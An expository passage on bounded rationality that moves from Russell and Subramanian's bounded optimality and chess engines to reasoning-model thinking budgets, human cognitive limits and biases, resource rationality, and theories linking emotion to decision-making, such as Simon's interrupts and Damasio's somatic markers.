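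Perfect rationality requires the best of every conceivable way of responding to events, including ways that no program could carry out in time. Bounded optimality considers only the programs that the machine can run, so it is always achievable. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, about 67 million, so it can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Most of these programs can't play legal chess, but because their number is finite, at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

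Judging whole programs also changes what counts as a mistake. A machine might follow a simple reflex that takes no time and has an average value of 9.9 per decision, because on rare occasions it goes badly wrong. Checking for the rare bad case would raise the average to 10, but each check would subtract 0.3, so the checking program would be worth only 9.7. When the reflex fails, the machine takes a bad action that checking would have prevented. The machine is still bounded-optimal if no other program does better overall, although it would look irrational if judged one action at a time.

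The utility function belongs to the designer. A bounded-optimal program may contain no utilities or probabilities at all, provided that it gets good results.

### What the 1995 paper proves

Russell and Subramanian prove their results for very simple agents, such as a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has a set of reading procedures, each with a known running time and accuracy, and its program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using the best answer it has so far.

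If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the best program runs the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of computing instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program still runs a single procedure, the one with the highest accuracy after that deduction. When the deadline is uncertain, it becomes useful to run several procedures in sequence. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unread letter scores nothing.

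| Program | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Slow only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 |

The combined program has a rough answer after 2 seconds and a good one after 7. Russell and Subramanian give methods for finding the best sequence of procedures from any given set. Their simulation of the sorter had 40 neural networks to choose from. At around six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

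They also prove that a program can cope without knowing what kind of deadline it faces. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds, and so on. If it is interrupted just before 15 seconds have passed, it has finished the 4-second program and nearly finished the 8-second one. The longest program it has completed always ran for more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

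This is a real guarantee that requires only a modest concession, but it covers only uncertainty about time. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once the choice includes more complicated programs.

### Why chess engines win without playing perfectly

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, recommended chess as a starting problem in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution. A perfect solution, however, would require searching far too many lines of play. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and 40 moves by each side give $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$. Skipping provably irrelevant lines can at best double how far ahead a program looks for the same effort.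 That would still leave about $10^{60}$ lines, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than $10^{43}$ years.

So a chess engine follows moves and replies only to a certain depth, quickly estimates a score for each position it reaches there, and works backwards, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second, and its engineers had built most of its scoring system by hand. Stockfish, a leading free engine, scores positions with a neural network that learned from examples. When its developers introduced the network in 2020, Stockfish took longer to score each position and so examined fewer a second, but it played better chess because the scores were more accurate.

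*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much thinking is worth. The paper compares the best move found by searching one step ahead with the best move found by searching 15 steps ahead, where a step is one player's move. In one position, the shallow search selects taking a pawn with the queen. The deeper search shows that this leaves Black's king undefended, so White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black can prevent the attack by offering to exchange queens, so the extra computation is worth a great deal. In another position, both searches select the same capture, so the extra computation is worth nothing.

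At a depth of 15, Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, yet it skips many lines because they look unpromising, without proof that they are. Russek and colleagues found that the search doesn't always identify the best move, so they compared the engine's preferred moves at every depth up to 16. An engine can make such errors and still win, because its opponent makes more and larger ones. Human experts examine far fewer positions and overlook some moves that the engine can find.

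People nevertheless seem to spend their thinking time sensibly. In more than 12 million online games, players took longer over positions where computation helped more. In ten-minute games, they thought for about 6.7 seconds longer on average when computation raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit. Within a single player's game, though, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was weak, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

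Part of the reason must be that nobody knows what thinking will reveal before doing it. The player in the earlier example is right to think even though she has only a 20% chance of learning something useful. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the *expected* benefit of thinking, given how uncertain the quick evaluations were. This estimate predicted thinking time even in positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice.

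### How long should a reasoning model think?

A reasoning model has the same problem as the chess player, but with tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of seconds. Each token it generates while reasoning costs money and delays the answer. Some developers let customers set a thinking budget, which limits how many tokens the model can use before it answers.

Early reasoning models often wasted tokens. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that one of them, QwQ, worked through 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. The solutions after the first had almost no value because they were unlikely to change the answer.

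Extra thinking can help on harder questions. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues directly controlled how long a model thought. When the model was about to stop, their software removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Forcing the model to continue too many times sent it into repetitive loops.

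Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the best use of computation depends on how hard the question is for the model. By adapting to difficulty, they used about a quarter of the computation to match a standard method of generating many answers and picking the best. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little. We would expect this from the value of computation, because more thought is wasted both on questions the model has already answered correctly and on those it has almost no chance of solving. A single budget for all questions will therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

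### Deciding how much to think

One objection is that deciding whether to think also takes thought. The chess player gained only 0.1 from her extra second, so if working out the value of that second took time worth 0.2, she would end up with 9.9 and should have moved at once. She could first consider whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

Type II rationality has a serious problem. Finding the best sequence of thoughts can be harder than making the original decision, as Russell and Subramanian point out. Good himself proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical rule for controlling a chess program's search, but it was far from the best possible rule.

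Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the agent doesn't have to justify each thought. The program might contain a crude rule such as "think longer when the top two moves are close", which takes almost no time to apply. The program's value already accounts for the time the rule takes and the mistakes it causes. If a more elaborate rule would lower that value, the best program won't contain it.

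The designer then has to find the program, and may have to search an enormous space to do so. Russell and Subramanian accept this. They expect that learning will do much of the searching and that the details of the best designs may be "rather arcane". They cite an essay on how a philosophy department should choose its doctoral students, in which Dennett concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers bounded optimality too difficult to achieve in practice. He prefers programs that reason about their own problem-solving as they run. Such programs must again spend time deciding how much to think, though a quick enough rule can keep that time short.

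### An environment nobody fully knows

The best program also depends on how likely different environments are, and a designer can get those probabilities wrong. When letters came at random intervals of up to 10 seconds, the postcode reader did best by running the quick procedure and then the slow one. If letters actually come exactly 6 seconds apart, that program never finishes the slow procedure and is right 60% of the time, while the slow procedure alone would be right 90% of the time. The designer calculated correctly but assumed the wrong arrival times.

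Learning from experience helps if the future resembles the past. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program built from learned procedures will probably come close to the best one, with a shortfall that depends on how accurate the procedures and the estimates of their quality are. The proof assumes that letters keep arriving from the same source in the same proportions. Russell and Subramanian call this kind of assumption too restrictive, because an agent that learns may change what happens to it next. A designer who wants a program that does well in every possible environment must assign each environment a probability, and so faces AIXI's problem of choosing a prior.

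Nobody can therefore say how far Stockfish falls short of the best possible program for an ordinary laptop, but its developers can improve it without knowing that. They play a modified version against the current one for thousands of games, on comparable hardware with the same time limits, and keep the change if the modified version scores better. This compares two values of $V$ without finding the maximum, and works because the rules of chess stay the same. Developers of a general assistant can run similar comparisons, but their test questions may not resemble what people ask it next year.

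## How does human thinking differ from the ideal?

People also have to act in limited time, with brains they cannot replace. A perfect reasoner considers every possibility at once and works out the consequences without effort, whereas a person can keep about four things in mind, follows one line of thought at a time and learns from a single life. Psychologists have measured these limits fairly well, but they disagree about whether people's mistakes are plain errors or a side effect of a sensible way of coping with the limits.

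### About four things in mind

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller roughly estimated its capacity at seven "chunks", where a chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks to someone who knows of the FBI and CIA, and six to someone who doesn't. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the real limit is three to five chunks. The contents fade within 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

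*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently repeating a list of words. The participants recalled about three chunks however long the list was, and a pair of words they had learned together counted as one chunk. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure this limit on memory, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, but the range in dispute is tiny compared with what perfect rationality requires. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, too many for a person to keep a separate probability for each in mind. A perfect reasoner with 100 such facts has consistent probabilities for all of the roughly $10^{30}$ combinations.

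### Ten bits a second

Deliberate thought is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, where one bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second.

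Her fingers might limit her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One champion inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second without having to move quickly. Their figure of 10 bits a second is approximate, and their other estimates range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

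The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so nearly all of that information has no effect on what the person does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover when they trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

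*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of ten bits a second covers only what changes the outcome of a task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. The rate doesn't measure how much work the brain does. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves supplies about 5 bits, the same as if she had picked a move on a whim.

Much of the brain's work happens in parallel. The retina sends a million signals at once, and about 10,000 modules in the visual cortex analyse different patches of the scene at the same time. But even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to run 1,000 thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery". One proposal is that early nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food, and because an animal is in one place and can only go one way, it never needed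 to consider several routes at once. This may explain where the limit came from, but not what in the brain imposes it today.

### One life and a narrow channel

A person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle add to this, but know of no convincing account of how. A perfectly rational agent could have no more evidence than this, but it would still draw every conclusion the evidence supports.

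Telling a friend all of this knowledge, also at 10 bits a second, would take another 100 years. A typical American home internet connection, which Zimmer puts at 262 million bits a second, could copy the same amount in about two minutes.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known evidence that people break the rules of probability comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Rapaport (2007), in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, reproduces a version with eight statements about her to rank by probability. One is that Linda is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. When people chose between only these two, 85% thought the second more likely, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

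This can't be right. If five in every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

They argued that people use a heuristic called representativeness, judging how well a statement fits the description instead of working out how probable it is. A feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than just a bank teller does.

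Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 people five statements to rank, including only one of the two about bank tellers. The feminist bank teller had a mean rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Nobody contradicted themselves, because nobody ranked both statements. But the result rules out the objection that people rank the feminist bank teller higher only because, seeing both statements, they take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

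The effect is real but depends on how researchers ask the question. Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 such women fit each statement. Charness and colleagues found that small payments for a correct answer also made the mistake less common, and that people who could discuss the problem in groups of three did better still. In a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, the effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James, so it may not extend to every description.

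### A disease that will kill 600 people

In the 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between the same options, described in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
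|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all are saved: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies: 78% |

A perfectly rational agent could prefer either option, depending on how it values lives, but its preference would not change with the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a guide from an open-research group, emphasises that losing €20 hurts more than finding €20 pleases. That alone cannot produce the reversal, because both options in the second wording involve losses and so both get the extra weight. The explanation also depends on each additional life counting for less than the one before. If, for example, the value of a gain or loss grew with the square root of the number of lives,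 saving 200 for certain would be worth 14.1 and the gamble only 8.2, so people would choose certainty. For deaths, the certain option would score −20 and the gamble −16.3, so they would gamble.

In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of the Many Labs project. The preference shifted in the same direction, but the effect was about half as large. David Mandel suggested that people may hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and the effect disappeared in his experiments when he added "exactly". Other researchers still found the effect with unambiguous wording, so the misunderstanding probably explains only part of it.

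### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. In this effect, called anchoring, people's estimates shift towards the first number they see, even when it is random and therefore irrelevant to the question.

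Many Labs also tested anchoring and found even larger effects than the original experiments did. In one question, the researchers told some participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000 miles. Because these anchors were not random, people might reasonably have treated them as hints. The results therefore show clearly that anchors influence estimates, but they are weaker evidence of irrationality than the wheel experiment.

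### Are these mistakes?

Kahneman regarded departures like these, and the Allais choices, as systematic errors. Keith Stanovich agrees. He and Richard West found that students with higher scores on American college entrance tests were more likely to give the standard answer to several such problems, including Linda. They argue that it would be odd for the most able reasoners to follow the standard more often if it were wrong. The argument is suggestive, but people who are good at tests may also be good at guessing which answer the examiner wants.

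The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that this research judges people by the wrong standard. He considers a heuristic rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, and calls this ecological rationality. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and chose the city they recognised. This heuristic works because larger cities get into the news more often. It would fail for someone comparing Chernobyl with an unfamiliar Chinese city of several million people.

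Simple rules can also beat elaborate calculations when information is scarce. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods for choosing an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 was consistently better on new data. Each had to estimate many quantities from limited records, and the errors in those estimates cancelled the benefit of the calculation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention similar successes for tallying, which means counting the reasons on each side without weighting them. When one option is at least as good as another on every count, no set of positive weights could make it score lower.

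Kahneman and Stanovich accept that heuristics usually work. They disagree with Gigerenzer mainly about where heuristics fail and how often. Gigerenzer thinks laboratory puzzles remove the cues that make heuristics accurate, whereas Stanovich points out that modern life is full of advertisers and salespeople who know the shortcuts and design situations to exploit them.

### Paying for each adjustment

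Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a third interpretation, resource rationality. It is the hypothesis that people make near-optimal use of limited time and computation, much as a bounded-optimal program does. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, writes the goal as choosing the computation $c$ that maximises

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

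Here $p_c(x \mid a)$ is the probability the person assigns to outcome $x$ of action $a$ after doing the computation. More thinking may improve this estimate, and so the choice of action, but it also takes more time and effort.

On this account, a person who sees 65 on the wheel starts there and adjusts in small steps towards an estimate that fits what she knows. Suppose her knowledge supports an estimate of 35, each step halves the remaining error, and each point of error carries a penalty of 1. The best place to stop depends on the penalty for each step.

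| Steps | Error left | Total cost at 3 a step | Total cost at 6 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 12.75 | 21.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 13.88 | 25.88 |

If each step carries a penalty of 3, she should stop after three steps, and if the penalty is 6, she should stop after two. Either way, the penalty for continuing until the anchor no longer mattered would outweigh the gain. Someone who starts at 10 should also stop early, but on the other side of 35, so the two give different answers even though they know the same things.

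Lieder and colleagues tested this in 2018 by varying the penalties for time and errors separately. As they had predicted, people adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for errors was higher and less far when the penalty for time was higher. Tversky and Kahneman, however, had reported that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel. The account can still explain this if people would have learned little about the UN by thinking longer, but in that case the effect is partly due to a lack of knowledge.

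### One and done

In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul, Griffiths and two colleagues asked how many possibilities a person should imagine before making a decision. They treated each imagined possibility as a sample, which comes to mind in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. Someone who is 70% confident that the bus will be late imagines a late bus seven times in ten. If she bases her decision on a single sample, she will bet on a late bus only 70% of the time, while a perfect reasoner would bet on it every time.

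This costs surprisingly little. Suppose she answers many questions with two possible answers, her confidence in the first answer is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, and she is well calibrated. If she takes an odd number of samples, $k$, and goes with the majority, her average chance of being right is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k+1}{4(k+2)}$$

Say that each sample takes a second, and that reading a question and giving the answer take ten more.

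| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 67% | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 |
| 5 | 71% | 171 |
| 101 | 75% | 24 |

One sample gives her two-thirds of what she could gain by thinking, and taking more leaves her time for fewer questions. If reading and answering a question takes a minute instead of ten seconds, three samples are slightly better than one. A decision about surgery matters a great deal and she will make it only once, so the extra eight percentage points are easily worth a few minutes.

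### Can the theory explain anything at all?

Critics complain that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable goals, beliefs and costs. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism of Bayesian models of the mind in 2012, comparing them to just-so stories. It also applies to resource rationality. In the wheel example, a cost of 3 per step gives estimates of about 39 and 32. Raising the cost to 6 gives about 43 and 29, much closer to the real medians of 45 and 25. The closer match is not evidence for the theory, because nobody measured the cost of a step. Shah's utility function for a twitching robot has the same weakness, because it was chosen to fit the robot's behaviour.

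Lieder and Griffiths can reply that their later experiments set the costs in advance and predicted what would change. This partly answers the objection. The experiments show that people think harder when accuracy earns them more money, which a theory of fixed, careless shortcuts would not predict. But someone using a poor method might also try harder for more money, so the experiments do not show that people are close to the best possible method. To show that, a researcher would have to know which computations the brain can perform and what each one costs.

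### Kirk, Spock and the two systems

Many people know this research through Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is quick, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. In Linda's case, System 1 produces the answer that fits her description, and System 2 could check it against the conjunction rule but often doesn't. Scientific American compares System 1 to Captain Kirk and System 2 to Spock.

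Kahneman thought that intuition should sometimes prevail over Spock's deliberate reasoning. An experienced firefighter may sense that a building is unsafe before he can say why, because he recognises cues from earlier fires. According to Kahneman, such intuitions deserve trust if the environment has stable regularities and the person has had long practice with them. These conditions hold in chess but not in the stock market. Kirk's instincts about his own crew may therefore be sound, but he lacks the practice to rely on them with an alien species he has just met.

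The two systems are less clearly separated than the two officers. David Melnikoff and John Bargh pointed out in 2018 that the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together. A skilled typist works quickly and with little effort, as in System 1, but also deliberately, as in System 2. Quick thinking can also be logical. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer under a tight deadline while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider. Those who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time.

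Jonathan Evans and Stanovich defend a narrower theory, in which the two types of thinking differ in whether they need working memory, and differences in speed or accuracy are only typical. This version withstands the objections better. It also makes Spock a poor symbol for System 2, because deliberate human thought depends on working memory, which holds about four chunks. Such thought can follow rules that intuition ignores, but it is far from perfect reasoning.

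### Three limits that machines need not share

Griffiths traces what is unique about human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. These limits shape the problems human minds have to solve, so we might expect a machine without them to think differently.

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. A human lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing them all. People therefore need strong inductive biases, tendencies to favour some conclusions before the data are conclusive, and evolution supplies many of them. Like AIXI with its two buttons, people also gain more from trying something new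 when they have more chances left to use what they learn, which may be why children explore so much.

Limited computation makes people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need about 50 moves. They first complete one side or reach some other subgoal, using a set of memorised sequences that fits in a short booklet. A computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in a huge table. Some moves by AI systems have seemed alien to Go experts for a similar reason. The programs choose moves that slightly raise the chance of winning many turns later, even if those moves serve no intermediate aim that a person would recognise. In Griffiths's view, limited computation also explains why psychologists see people as error-prone while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve. People have to use heuristics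 that sometimes fail, and they have become very good at making the most of their limited computation.

People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so their communication is limited and they have to teach, write and divide up work. Scientific journals let a researcher use the results of thousands of other people's work. A machine can pass on what it has learned by copying its data, without language or lessons.

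Griffiths would expect a machine that faced all three human limits to resemble people in some ways. One example is a space probe with little power, a slow link to Earth and no time to wait for instructions. Reasoning models face a limit on computation too, since every token costs money. A language model may also acquire human habits from its training text, a possibility his argument does not cover. People with all three limits wrote that text, so the model may learn to divide a problem into steps, or to get the Linda problem wrong, even where its hardware does not require it.

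## Does an intelligent mind need emotions?

Herbert Simon, who proposed satisficing, thought that a mind with many goals and little time needs something like emotion, though people often see emotion as interfering with reason. Whether he was right depends on what "emotion" means.

### Three things called emotion

Sometimes "emotion" just means having preferences. Hume's passions included every desire, and a mind without desires would have no reason to act. In this sense, any agent that maximises expected utility has emotions, so the claim that an intelligent agent needs them is true but trivial.

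The word "emotion" can also mean a control signal, a state that interrupts what a mind is doing, redirects its attention and changes its priorities. For example, when a woman planning her dinner as she crosses a road hears a horn, fear makes her stop planning and jump.

Finally, it can mean felt experience, such as what it is like for her to be afraid. These things do not always occur together. A smoke alarm interrupts a household, but it has no preferences and presumably feels nothing. A person can also be deeply moved by a piece of music without being interrupted by it.

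### Many goals and one processor

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do, because human thought is never free of feeling and serves many motives at once. Simon (1967) replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* with a theory of how an information-processing system could have both features.

Simon assumed that a person can attend to only a few things at a time. She can still serve many goals without emotion, by putting them in a queue or by looking for an action that satisfies several at once. For example, a man who eats legally bought roast beef in his dinner jacket satisfies his hunger while obeying the law and a dress code. She also needs rules for when to leave a task, and these don't require emotion either. She might stop when she has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when every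 method she knows has failed.

The queue fails when a task can't wait. Suppose a ship's computer is 5 minutes into a 40-minute navigation problem when the hull starts to leak, leaving the crew 15 minutes of air. If the computer finishes that problem before checking anything else, the crew will die. Simon concluded that such a system needs a process that keeps watch while other work goes on, and the ability to interrupt that work. Keeping watch can take little time. Checking the air for one second of every minute would add less than a minute to the navigation problem.

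In people, Simon identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion. Sudden noises, hunger and alarming memories can set it off. It usually helps, because it replaces the current goal with a more urgent one, but a stimulus that keeps interrupting can prevent any organised response. Practice reduces the need for interruption. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off her conversation to look at the road, but with experience she learns to talk and balance at the same time. Simon largely set aside the feelings that come with an interruption, and he doubted that his theory covered the emotion people feel when listening to music.

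A perfectly rational agent would not need an interrupt, because its thinking takes no time and it can reconsider everything at every instant. Simon's argument therefore applies only to minds with limited computation, which includes every mind that anyone could build.

### Why robots might get upset

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher extended Simon's argument from people to machines. They described emotions as the result of interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, in which one motive can disturb the processes that serve another. Beaudoin and Sloman later stressed, in *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (1991), that people have many independent motives, which do not all derive from one top-level goal. They called a motive's power to seize attention its "insistence".

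A machine has to estimate insistence before it has thought the matter through, so the estimate must be quick and will often be wrong. Suppose the ship's computer loses 1 point if it stops to investigate and 100 points if it ignores a real leak. It should stop whenever the chance of a leak is above 1%. As many as 99 of every 100 interruptions could then be false alarms, so the computer might seem nervous to an observer even though it was using the best available rule.

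The argument proves that the machine in this example needs the alarm. It doesn't need the false alarms, which are a side effect of making the alarm sensitive enough. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, wrote that the mechanisms such an agent requires are "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, in *Mental Perturbance*, connect a similar loss of control with worry and rumination, in which a thought keeps returning although it does no good. HAL's remark that it cannot rid itself of its suspicions about the mission sounds like a mild case of this.

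An article excerpted on MindBlog (2017) goes further, arguing that a robot's designers should let emotion and motivation influence, and be influenced by, every part of the system, because a separate mechanism that only biases decisions is too limited. Brains may work this way, but Simon's argument requires less, since a computer with one simple alarm can still save the crew.

### Elliot's afternoons

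The best-known human evidence comes from Damasio's work with brain-damaged patients. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, a successful businessman in his thirties who developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards his memory, language and intelligence were normal or better, but he could no longer manage his life. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him. He then put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, and he divorced twice.

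Damasio noticed that Elliot told this story without distress. When researchers showed him pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Yet he did well on laboratory tests of social reasoning. Given an awkward situation, he could list the possible responses and predict their consequences. After one test, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

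Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that experience attaches bodily feelings to kinds of action. When someone considers a choice that once turned out badly, she gets an unpleasant feeling about it before she has weighed its costs. Such feelings rule out most options, so she only has to reason about the few that remain. Without them, Elliot had to compare every option.

Elliot's trouble resembles the stopping problem that any limited reasoner faces, because the time he spent on filing systems was worth far more than the difference between them. But one case can't show that his missing feelings caused the trouble. The damaged region may have several functions, so the injury could have dulled his feelings and separately impaired his judgment.

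### Four decks of cards

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a laboratory version of the problem, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a loss. The experimenter ends the game after 100 cards but doesn't tell the player this in advance.

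| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually sampled every deck, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept going back to A and B and ran out of money.

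The researchers later measured the electrical conductivity of the players' skin, which rises when a person sweats. In both groups, it rose after a win or a loss. With experience, the healthy players also began to show this response *before* they took a card from A or B, as if the prospect made them uneasy. The patients never developed this early response.

In a 1997 paper in *Science*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. The healthy players showed the skin response and began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out how the game was arranged but chose well, while three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does.

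### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that conclusion in 2004. The original questions were open-ended, so players might have known something useful that they didn't mention. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck on a numerical scale, say how much they expected to win or lose from it, and choose the deck they would keep if they could have only one. When players chose well, they could nearly always report that those decks were better. Their reports were often more accurate than their choices.

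This removes most of the evidence that the body reacts to the bad decks before the player knows they are bad. Feelings could still affect the choice, because a player can both know that deck A is bad and dread it. Bechara and Damasio replied that their main claim concerned the patients, some of whom knew the right strategy and failed to follow it. That finding still stands, but it is based on three patients.

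Other experiments make the patients' failure harder to interpret. The first eight cards in deck B bring gains and the ninth brings a large loss, so anyone who judges by early results will prefer it to deck D. The patients may simply have had trouble giving up a first impression. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players.

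The skin responses are also ambiguous. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the amounts so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players showed stronger responses before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. In that version, at least, the response reflected how much was at stake and did not act as a warning. The task shows fairly convincingly that this kind of brain damage can impair decisions, but the evidence that it does so by removing a bodily signal is much weaker.

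### When feeling less pays more

Damasio also described a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory on icy roads. The driver ahead of him braked in panic on a patch of ice and went into a ditch, but the patient drove calmly over the same patch. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, and the patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

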